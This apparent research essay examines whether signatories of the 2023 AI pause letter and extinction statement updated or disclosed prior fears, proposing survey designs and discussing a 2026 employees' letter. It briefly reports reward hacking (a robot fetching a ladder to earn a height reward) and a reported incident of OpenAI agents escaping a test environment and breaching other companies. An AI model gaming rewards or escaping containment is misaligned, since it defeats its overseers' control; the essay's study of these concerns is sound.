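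In a summary for Communications of the ACM, Struckman and Kupiec write that every interviewee considered the rapid development and deployment of advanced AI inappropriate and potentially very dangerous. This was the only point they all agreed on, and it is unsurprising, since all of them had signed a letter asking for a slowdown. Their lack of interest in extinction is more informative, because the letter had raised the subject and they could easily have gone along with it. Wired, in a passage quoted by MIT News, reported that "relatively few" of the letter's signatories saw a looming threat to humanity, but interviews with 37 volunteers can't establish that about thousands of people.

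### What was new to them

Struckman and Kupiec never asked what people had believed before ChatGPT, in either their twenty-question form or their eleven-question one. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed, for example, that artificial general intelligence was likely within a lifetime and that AI would do more good than harm. Someone who strongly agreed with the first statement could have believed it long before ChatGPT or only since its release.

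A few people mentioned their past views anyway.

| Signatory | What he said | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Chuck Anderson, Colorado State University | He had worried "for years" that poorly reviewed papers and the popular press were leading people to misunderstand AI and neglect its harms | An old worry, but not about extinction |
| Alessandro Perilli, formerly of Red Hat | He had never before felt that technology seriously threatened jobs, and now the risk felt "so tangible and so real" | A changed belief about jobs |
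| Samuel Tenka, MIT | Much of what creative workers do could, "surprisingly", be automated | Surprise at what AI could do |
| Phillip Isola, MIT | He had always supported open-source technology, but found it "deeply uncomfortable" to consider whether these models should be open | Doubt about an old principle |
| Andrew Barto, University of Massachusetts | He used to enjoy it when his systems did something unexpected, but it seemed less "cool" in a product available to the world | An old observation in new circumstances |

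Perilli's remark is the clearest example of a changed view. Until about December 2022 he ran one of the world's biggest automation projects, so he had thought more than most people about machines replacing human work. But none of the five is quoted as saying that ChatGPT or GPT-4 changed his mind about extinction, or that he had been hiding a fear of it. This is only weak evidence against either possibility, because Struckman and Kupiec chose the quotations to illustrate present worries.

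Barto later signed the extinction-risk statement as well. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. He told Struckman that such a system will optimise whatever objective people give it, which may not be what they want, and that they can't know beforehand what it will come up with. He had discussed this in his textbook, citing the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In 2023, it bothered him that companies were ignoring ordinary engineering practice. He said a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge wouldn't just build one and let the public try it.

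Other signatories made similar complaints. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called the whole approach "bad engineering" and compared it to a railway company that moved fast and broke things. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought the companies feared that the winner would take the entire market. He had some reason to think so, since Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today" when the company launched its new Bing search in February 2023.

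ChatGPT started this race, so it may have changed what these signatories believed about companies, as it may have for Hinton. How that affected their view of extinction depended on what they already believed. For someone like Koppel, careless companies raise the conditional risk, while someone like Vardi could expect more fraud and unemployment without raising their estimate of that risk.

The idea that signatories were disclosing worries they had previously hidden explains this group poorly. Professors could talk about misinformation, fraud and lost jobs before 2023 without being ridiculed, so most of these signatories had little to hide. Outsiders also learned less from their signatures than it might seem, since anyone could learn about the AI race from Nadella. Experts were more useful on how little anyone understood the models, and several said that nobody could explain how the models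 reached their answers.

### Did they sign before GPT-4 came out?

Struckman and Kupiec write that the Future of Life Institute had collected signatures from hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures "weeks before the letter was published". If that is right, and the letter was published on 22 March, many of them must have signed before GPT-4's release on 14 March, so the release could not have been their reason for signing.

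This is hard to accept because the letter names GPT-4 and cites Microsoft's *Sparks* paper, which came out on 22 March itself. The organisers may have known enough about GPT-4 to name it in an early draft and added the citation later. A simpler explanation is that Struckman and Kupiec were counting from 29 March, when the letter became news. Two weeks before that was 15 March, the day after GPT-4's release.

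They give no source for the claim. Their longer form asked when respondents had first heard about the letter, which might have settled the matter, but their paper does not report the answers. Even if some people did sign in early March, that would rule out only GPT-4's release as a cause, not ChatGPT's, because ChatGPT had been public for three months by then.

### Signatories who had already said it

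The extinction-risk statement focused on the danger that most of Struckman and Kupiec's respondents played down. Several of its best-known signatories had been warning publicly about that danger for years.

In 2015, when Sam Altman was head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that it might wipe people out without being evil, while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria any harm. He said it was hard to know whether such machines were ten or a hundred years away, but thought it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to treat them as impossible or definitely far off.

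That June, Altman told an interviewer that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies" (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). He also said he might spend $100 billion on AI safety research if he were president. His blog post predates OpenAI, according to the forum post *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts machine intelligence*, so he can't have written it to advertise the company's products. That weakens the suspicion that he invented the danger in 2023 as marketing, though repeating it could still have been useful to him.

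Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had stated his views publicly even earlier, in a 2011 email interview for the *Interview Series On Risks From AI*. Assuming no wars or other disasters, he gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and ranked an engineered pathogen a close second. He guessed that the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI was "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and doubted that anyone had a good estimate.

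Legg's figures put the chance of human-level AI within twenty years, by 2031, at slightly over 50%. Rounding down to 50% gives:

lowest near-term risk = 50% × 5% = 2.5%

highest near-term risk = 50% × 50% = 25%

Even the lower figure is slightly above the 2.1% implied by the median answers in the AI Impacts survey of October 2023. By that measure, Legg in 2011 was at least as worried about the next twenty years as the typical AI researcher was after GPT-4. GPT-4 also roughly fit his timeline, so it gave him little reason to change it. He had predicted that serious study of these risks would remain fringe until people began to take the prospect of human-level AI within their lifetimes more seriously.

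Stuart Russell's warnings date from at least 2014. In the newspaper article *Stephen Hawking* (2014), Russell, Hawking, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake ever. That December, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge reported another of Russell's warnings in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). He thought no one needed to prove that AI would end the world, because a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" was enough.

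Russell also answered people who thought the danger was centuries away. In an essay on Edge, a website for essays by scientists, he recalled that Ernest Rutherford had declared that nobody would ever find a practical way to extract atomic energy. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. Russell's case for acting did not depend on a short timeline, so it did not need GPT-4.

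Altman, Legg and Russell may all have changed their timelines by 2023, but they didn't need to in order to sign, because they had already published the belief that the statement expressed. Altman had done so eight years earlier and Legg twelve, so neither was disclosing a hidden worry, which limits how widely Hendrycks's description of the statement as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders applies. An executive might still find it harder to repeat such a warning once he has investors and competitors. But for these three, the simplest explanation is that somebody asked them to sign a short sentence they already agreed with.

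### Reasons that had little to do with the models

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, took longer to decide. He told his biographer that he "thought long and hard" before signing (Mallaby 2026, *The Infinity Machine*). He would have liked an extra sentence about AI's benefits, but he signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk, which he associated with Yann LeCun. He said nobody knew how large the risk was or when it would arrive, but it wasn't zero. Afterwards, if someone cited LeCun's view that a safety debate was unnecessary, others could point to Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Hassabis.

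By his own account, Hassabis signed to help win an argument with another famous scientist, which had become more important because governments and the public were now listening. He describes neither updating nor disclosure, since he doesn't say that ChatGPT alarmed him or that he had been afraid to speak. But he was recalling a decision from about three years earlier. He also had a reason to seem steady, because an executive who says a competitor's product frightened him invites awkward questions about his own.

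Hassabis had refused to sign the pause letter because he doubted a pause would help, so his refusal is little evidence of how much he feared AI. He doubted that China would stop or that anyone could check compliance. He also thought a long pause might make matters worse, because chips would keep improving. When it ended, a programmer at home might have the computing power of today's data centres, and the outcome would depend on "random actors" instead of a few companies whose leaders knew one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was far more pessimistic, also refused to sign, because he thought a pause was much too weak.

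Robert O'Callahan, an engineer at Google, considered similar objections and signed anyway. In *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter* (O'Callahan, 2023), he judged that any sudden jump in AI's abilities after a pause was unlikely to outweigh the benefits of pausing. He also thought China was too far behind, and too wary of social disruption, to race ahead. O'Callahan and Hassabis both took the possibility of catastrophe seriously, but only O'Callahan signed because they disagreed about whether a pause would help.

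O'Callahan doubted that the pause would happen. He worried about losing control of AI, mass unemployment and criminals having powerful tools, and thought it absurd that governments regulated food and drugs but not AI. He doesn't say how long he had held these views. He was working for Google when he wrote this under his own name, and he said the opinions were his own. Working at Google evidently didn't stop everyone from speaking out, though Hinton was much better known than O'Callahan.

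In a comment on O'Callahan's post, another signatory, Josh Cogliati, mentioned ChatGPT as a small reason for hope. He saw no chance of controlling superintelligent AI, but thought people might end up with an ethical one, because ChatGPT understood human ethics better than any program he could write. (He added that a being may know what is good and not do it.)

Scott Niekum, a robotics researcher at the University of Massachusetts, gave a reason closer to a change of mind. He signed the extinction-risk statement and explained why to NPR the next day, in an interview that Michigan Public published as *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed* (2023). He said safety research had lagged behind the "huge gain of capabilities" and researchers needed time and money to catch up. He gave the example of a robot that earns a reward for every inch it rises off the ground.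 Its owner wants it to jump, but it fetches a ladder and climbs.

That problem is much older than ChatGPT, and Niekum's interest in it was public, since his laboratory has the word "aligned" in its name. It is unclear from the published interview whether the growing gap between what AI could do and what researchers knew about controlling it changed his mind or confirmed a view he had held for years.

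### A signature by mistake

Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, signed the extinction-risk statement although he did not believe AI threatened humanity with extinction. Two days after the statement's release, he explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023) that he had noticed the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which seemed reasonable to him, but had paid too little attention to the word "extinction". The headlines surprised him, and he wrote that he should learn not to sign group statements.

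Schneier quoted his 2018 book, in which he had said he was less worried about AI than about the technologies leading up to it, whose security risks were already present. His opinion in 2023 was much the same, so his signature did not mean that he had come to fear extinction in the meantime. He also agreed with three other writers that most signatories expected runaway AI to require a major scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee, though this was their impression and not a survey result.

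Nobody seems to have counted how many signatories left a usable record of their views before ChatGPT. Altman, Legg, Russell, Bengio, Hinton, Gates, Barto and Schneier left one. Eight people would be about 2% of the more than 350 who signed the extinction-risk statement at its launch, and these eight are a poor sample of the rest because famous people publish more and give more interviews. For the pause letter, Struckman and Kupiec collected 37 contributions, equal to about 0.1% of the institute's final count of 31,810 names, and only a handful of those contributors mentioned their earlier views.

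## Observations that could tell the two explanations apart

Nobody recorded what the signatories privately believed about AI just before ChatGPT's release and again just before they signed. The evidence comes instead from forecasts, interviews, old publications and surveys of other researchers.

| Case | What it measures | Anonymous? | Same people twice? | Before the statements? | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
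| AI Impacts surveys, 2022 and 2023 | Timelines and conditional risk | Yes | No | 2022 survey only | Updating on timelines, neither on danger |
| Forecasting tournament and follow-up | Chance of explosive economic growth | Results given by group | Partly | Yes | Neither |
| Metaculus | Date of general AI | Pseudonyms allowed | No fixed group | Yes | Updating, mostly before ChatGPT |
| Sceptics and concerned experts, spring 2023 | Risk of catastrophe by 2100 | Results given by group | Yes | Between the two | Neither |
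| Caplan, Gates and Horvitz | Surprise at GPT-4 | No | Only Caplan, on exams | Mostly | Updating on what AI can do |
| Bengio | Timeline and worry | No | Yes | Earlier record | Updating |
| Hinton | Timeline and worry | No | Yes | Earlier record | Updating, then some disclosure |
| Hofstadter | Opinion of neural networks | No | Yes | Earlier record | Updating on timing |
| Interviewed pause-letter signatories | Reasons for signing | A few | No | No | Neither |
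| Altman, Legg and Russell | Published warnings | No | A warning, then a signature | Yes | Neither, since the worry was public |

The timeline shortened in most of the cases that include one, but at different times. Most of the change on Metaculus came months before ChatGPT, Hinton's may have begun with PaLM, and Bengio dates his to the winter after ChatGPT's release.

Grace and colleagues found that anonymous researchers' estimates of how likely an extremely bad outcome was did not rise between 2022 and 2023, while Bengio and Hinton became much more alarmed about AI. But journalists sought out Bengio and Hinton partly because they had changed their minds, so the two aren't a representative sample even of the signatories.

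The table contains little direct evidence of disclosure, apart from Hinton's caution while he worked at Google. This doesn't show that disclosure was rare, because nobody compared what similar AI researchers said in private and in public before ChatGPT.

### Five tests

Most of these tests work only if someone collects answers both before and after a new model appears.

| Test | Result if researchers updated | Result if they disclosed | Has anyone run it on AI researchers? |
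|---|---|---|---|
| Question the same people again | Their anonymous answers change | Their anonymous answers stay the same | Yes, from 2016 to 2019, but not across ChatGPT's release |
| Randomly assign people to answer anonymously or by name | Both sets of answers start level and rise together | Named answers start lower and catch up | Apparently not |
| List experiment | The hidden share rises | The hidden share starts high and stays there | Apparently not |
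| Dated private records | Worry first appears after the person has seen the new models | Worry appears before 30 November 2022 | Only piecemeal, mostly from published records of famous people |
| Compare early and late users of a model | Early users change their beliefs first | Early access makes no difference to beliefs | Only informally |

### Private and public answers in Pittsburgh

In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, the economists Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) used random assignment to study a different unpopular opinion, hostility to immigrants. They asked whether Donald Trump's victory in the 2016 US election had made Americans more hostile or only more willing to show hostility they already felt.

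Between August and October 2018, researchers recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. They offered each person an extra dollar to authorise a one-dollar donation to a group that campaigns to reduce immigration, and quoted the group's founder on the need for a European-American majority. They promised a random half that they would publish only percentages. They told the other half that they would post individual decisions on a website for all the local participants, and hinted that names might appear too.

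They also varied what participants believed about their neighbours by giving them one of two true statements. Half read that Trump had won Pittsburgh's metropolitan area, and the other half read that Hillary Clinton had won Pittsburgh's county.

| | Donated in private | Donated in public |
|---|---|---|
| Told that Clinton won | 30% | 20% |
| Told that Trump won | 31% | 33% |

Reading about Trump's victory instead of Clinton's made almost no difference to private donations but raised public ones by 13 percentage points. If the news had made people more hostile to immigrants, private donations should have risen too. Instead, about a third of those willing to donate in private seem to have held back in public when they thought their neighbours would disapprove.

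The online appendix to *From Extreme to Mainstream* describes a smaller experiment that the same economists ran around the election. In the two weeks before the vote, 54% of participants who had been given no information about Trump's chances donated in private and 34% in public. In the week after it, 49% donated in private and 48% in public. This also looks like disclosure, but the evidence is weaker because the p-value for the rise in public donations was .060, just above the usual cut-off of .05, and the later figures cover only people who came back for a second round.

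An investigator could have done the same with AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 by asking a random half to state their estimates of extinction risk under their own names. Another experiment based on the Pittsburgh design needs no new AI model. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, almost half of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. AI Impacts could have told a random half of its next sample about this result and then asked everyone whether they would sign a public warning. If the informed half had been more willing to sign but no more worried in their anonymous answers, fear of standing out must have been keeping some of them quiet.

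People who are afraid to answer by name may refuse, which would leave only the bolder ones in the named group and make the gap look too small, so the investigator would have to count refusals as well as answers. The test would also miss people who hide a worry from themselves, as Bengio seems to have done, because they would give the same answer in private and in public.

### Counting agreement without asking who agrees

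Some people won't trust a promise of anonymity. In a list experiment, they report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones.

Suppose an investigator shows a random half of a group of researchers four harmless statements, for example that peer review is too slow or that universities need more computing power. The other half see the same four and a sensitive one, that AI could well cause human extinction. The first half agree with 2.1 statements on average, and the second half with 2.5. Because the investigator assigned people at random, the two halves should hold similar views on the harmless statements, so the difference comes from the sensitive one:

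share who hold the sensitive view = 2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4, or about 40%

If only 15% of similar researchers agree with the sensitive statement under their own names, roughly 25% hold the view but hide it.

Running the experiment before and after ChatGPT would separate the explanations. With the same invented figures, the results might be:

| | Before: list experiment | Before: named answers | After: list experiment | After: named answers |
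|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone updated | 15% | 15% | 40% | 40% |
| Everyone disclosed | 40% | 15% | 40% | 40% |

Highly educated people do hide their opinions in surveys. Bursztyn and colleagues cite Janus (2010), who found that American college graduates showed less support for immigration restrictions when he asked them directly than when he used a less obtrusive method.

But a list experiment needs many people. Suppose 500 researchers see each list and the standard deviation of their counts is 1. The margin of error is then about 12 percentage points, so the true figure behind the 40% could be anywhere from 28% to 52%. To distinguish a ten-point rise between two surveys from chance, the investigator would need about 1,540 people to see each list in each survey, or more than 6,000 answers in all. That is over twice as many as AI Impacts received in 2023, and the investigator would still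 miss a real ten-point rise about half the time.

The method also gives less privacy to people who agree with all four harmless statements, because an answer of five reveals that they agree with the sensitive one too. It measures only a group's overall agreement, so opposite changes of mind would cancel out.

### Questioning the same researchers again

Surveying the same people again would reveal those opposite changes. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues did this for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), using respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 respondents. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 to their earlier answers about HLMI. The combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076.

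The team also surveyed a fresh sample of researchers in 2019, whose combined date was 2060. The 2016 respondents' date had been 2058 by the same method of averaging, or 2061 by AI Impacts' own method. The two samples' dates, averaged the same way, were therefore only two years apart, whereas the 49 people questioned twice apparently moved their dates fourteen years later. The fresh sample was given an easier definition of human-level AI (machines doing over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker), which may have hidden a similar shift.

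But 49 people are too few to settle the matter. The fourteen-year change was not statistically significant overall, and it depended on how the team asked the question. The p-value was .03 among people who gave probabilities for fixed years and .86 among those who gave years for fixed probabilities.

A similar follow-up to the 2022 survey would have been larger. If its 738 respondents had returned at the same rate, the number of matched answers would have been:

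738 × (49 ÷ 352) ≈ 103

The 103 returning respondents might be enough to detect a general shortening of timelines. But if GPT-4 had badly frightened one researcher in ten, only about ten of them would show it, and a few careless answers could obscure the change. People who return may also differ from those who don't. In 2019, 14% of those who replied had an undergraduate degree from Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not.

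Zhang and colleagues also found that the fresh sample expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, about 25 years sooner than the 2016 respondents had, possibly because of progress in language models. Yet the two groups gave almost the same dates for human-level AI. Because opinions about a particular task can change this much without changing the overall timeline, a re-survey has to ask directly about human-level AI and its dangers.

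It is too late to run this test on ChatGPT and GPT-4. Even if AI Impacts can still match its 2022 respondents to their answers, those people's opinions now reflect everything that has happened since. The follow-up would have needed one round between December 2022 and GPT-4's release, and another in the eight days between that release and the pause letter.

### Old emails and early access

Private records from those months may still exist. An investigator could choose fifty signatories of the extinction-risk statement at random and ask them for emails, referee reports and grant applications from 2021 to 2023 that discuss the dangers of AI. Someone else should then judge how worried the writer of each extract sounds, without knowing when it was written or what result the investigator hopes for.

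If most of the fifty had privately told friends about their fears before ChatGPT's release, that would be good evidence of disclosure. If they first raised the subject in December 2022, or in the week after GPT-4's release, that would suggest updating. But some people would refuse to share their correspondence, and others might share only the messages that support their current account. A lack of worried emails would also be ambiguous, because someone who hid a fear from colleagues may not have put it in writing either.

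An AI company could test the effect of early access much more cleanly than anyone did with GPT-4. OpenAI and Microsoft chose GPT-4's early testers, and nobody published what those testers had believed beforehand. A company could invite 400 outside researchers to try its next model and randomly choose 200 to get it a month early. An independent team would ask all 400 the same anonymous questions before and after that month. If the early users' timelines shortened more than the others', using the model had changed their beliefs. If both groups ended up equally worried but more of the early users said so publicly, using the model had made them more willing to speak.

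The two groups would have to keep quiet about what they had seen, or the late users would learn most of it from the early ones. The experiment would also miss anything people can learn without using a model, such as how fast competing companies rush to release their own.

### When one changed mind sets off the rest

In the earlier example of ten researchers, GPT-4 changed one person's mind and the other nine then disclosed worries they already held. An investigator using almost any of these tests would attribute the ten signatures mainly to disclosure. Anonymous surveys and a large enough list experiment would show that the share of researchers who were worried had risen from 90% to 100%, while the share who said so under their own names had risen from 0% to 100%. The nine would have old emails showing their concern. The investigator would be right about what those nine had believed, but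 might wrongly conclude that GPT-4 hardly mattered, even though nobody would have spoken without it.

To find out what started the chain, investigators need to measure people's thresholds for signing as well as their beliefs. They could ask researchers before and after a model's release whether they would sign a warning if no colleague had, if ten had, or if someone as eminent as Hinton had. In the example, only the researcher who became willing to go first would answer differently after GPT-4.

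People may misjudge their own courage, so the organisers of a statement should also record when each person signed and which names that person had already seen. In a field of 20,000 researchers, a survey might easily miss the two or three whose signatures led others to sign. The signing times would identify them, and an interviewer could then ask them what had changed.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

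On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they want the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for a slowdown now. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists 1,134 signatories that day, and Willison (2026) later reported 1,324.

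As in 2023, a striking event came just before the letter. On 21 July, seven days before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The breach may have changed employees' minds about the danger, or it may have prompted them to state an opinion they already held. Some may have signed before they knew of it.

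The signatories' published comments support both explanations. akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved on the day of publication, includes all 70 comments. Matthew Rahtz, who had evaluated AI models at Google for three years, wrote that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". His colleague Stephanie Chan said she kept being surprised "no matter how often I update my predictions". By Carlsmith's reasoning, someone repeatedly surprised in the same direction has been updating too little. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. The Center for AI Safety had also used the term "common knowledge" in 2023.

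People could sign without being alarmed about the present. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, for example, wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option to slow down. A few signatories also had dated records of their earlier views. O'Callahan had signed the pause letter three years earlier, and Carlsmith, by then at Anthropic, linked to an essay on restraining AI development that he had published in March, four months before the breach became public. But only about 6% of signatories commented, and their comments were public.

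Unlike the 2023 statements, the list let people sign without showing their names, and 267 of the 1,134 signatories (24%) did so. Evidently some employees still saw a downside to being named, even though Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed. The proportion does not show how many had changed their minds, because people chose whether to be anonymous. But if the organisers can tell when anonymous signatories later add their names, they could observe disclosure as it happens.

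For other employees, the pressure may have been to sign. OpenAI publicly welcomed the effort, in a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, so its staff had less to fear from signing and perhaps something to gain. A second experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues bears on how much such signatures reveal. They asked 1,830 Democrats to divide $2 between themselves and someone who had made the anti-immigration donation. The Democrats gave an average of 88 cents to people who had donated publicly in an area that Trump won, but 78 to 81 cents to those who had donated privately or in an area that Clinton won. The economists' explanation is that a public donor surrounded by Trump voters might only have been trying to fit in. For the same reason, a signature is weaker evidence of worry when an employee's bosses approve of signing than when they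 object.

To learn why people sign the next letter of this kind, an independent team would need to survey employees anonymously before it circulates. The survey should ask about their timeline, the conditional risk, the chance of catastrophe within twenty years, how many colleagues they think share their view, and how many would have to sign before they did. It should include people who never sign as well as those who do. Employees could choose a private code so the team can link their answers over time without knowing who they are.

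The organisers would have to record when each person signed, which names were visible at the time, and whether the person already knew about any recent incident or unreleased model. The team would then repeat its questions within days and again some months later to see whether any new alarm had lasted. Since nobody knows when the next incident or letter will come, the earlier answers would have to come from a survey already running every month or two.
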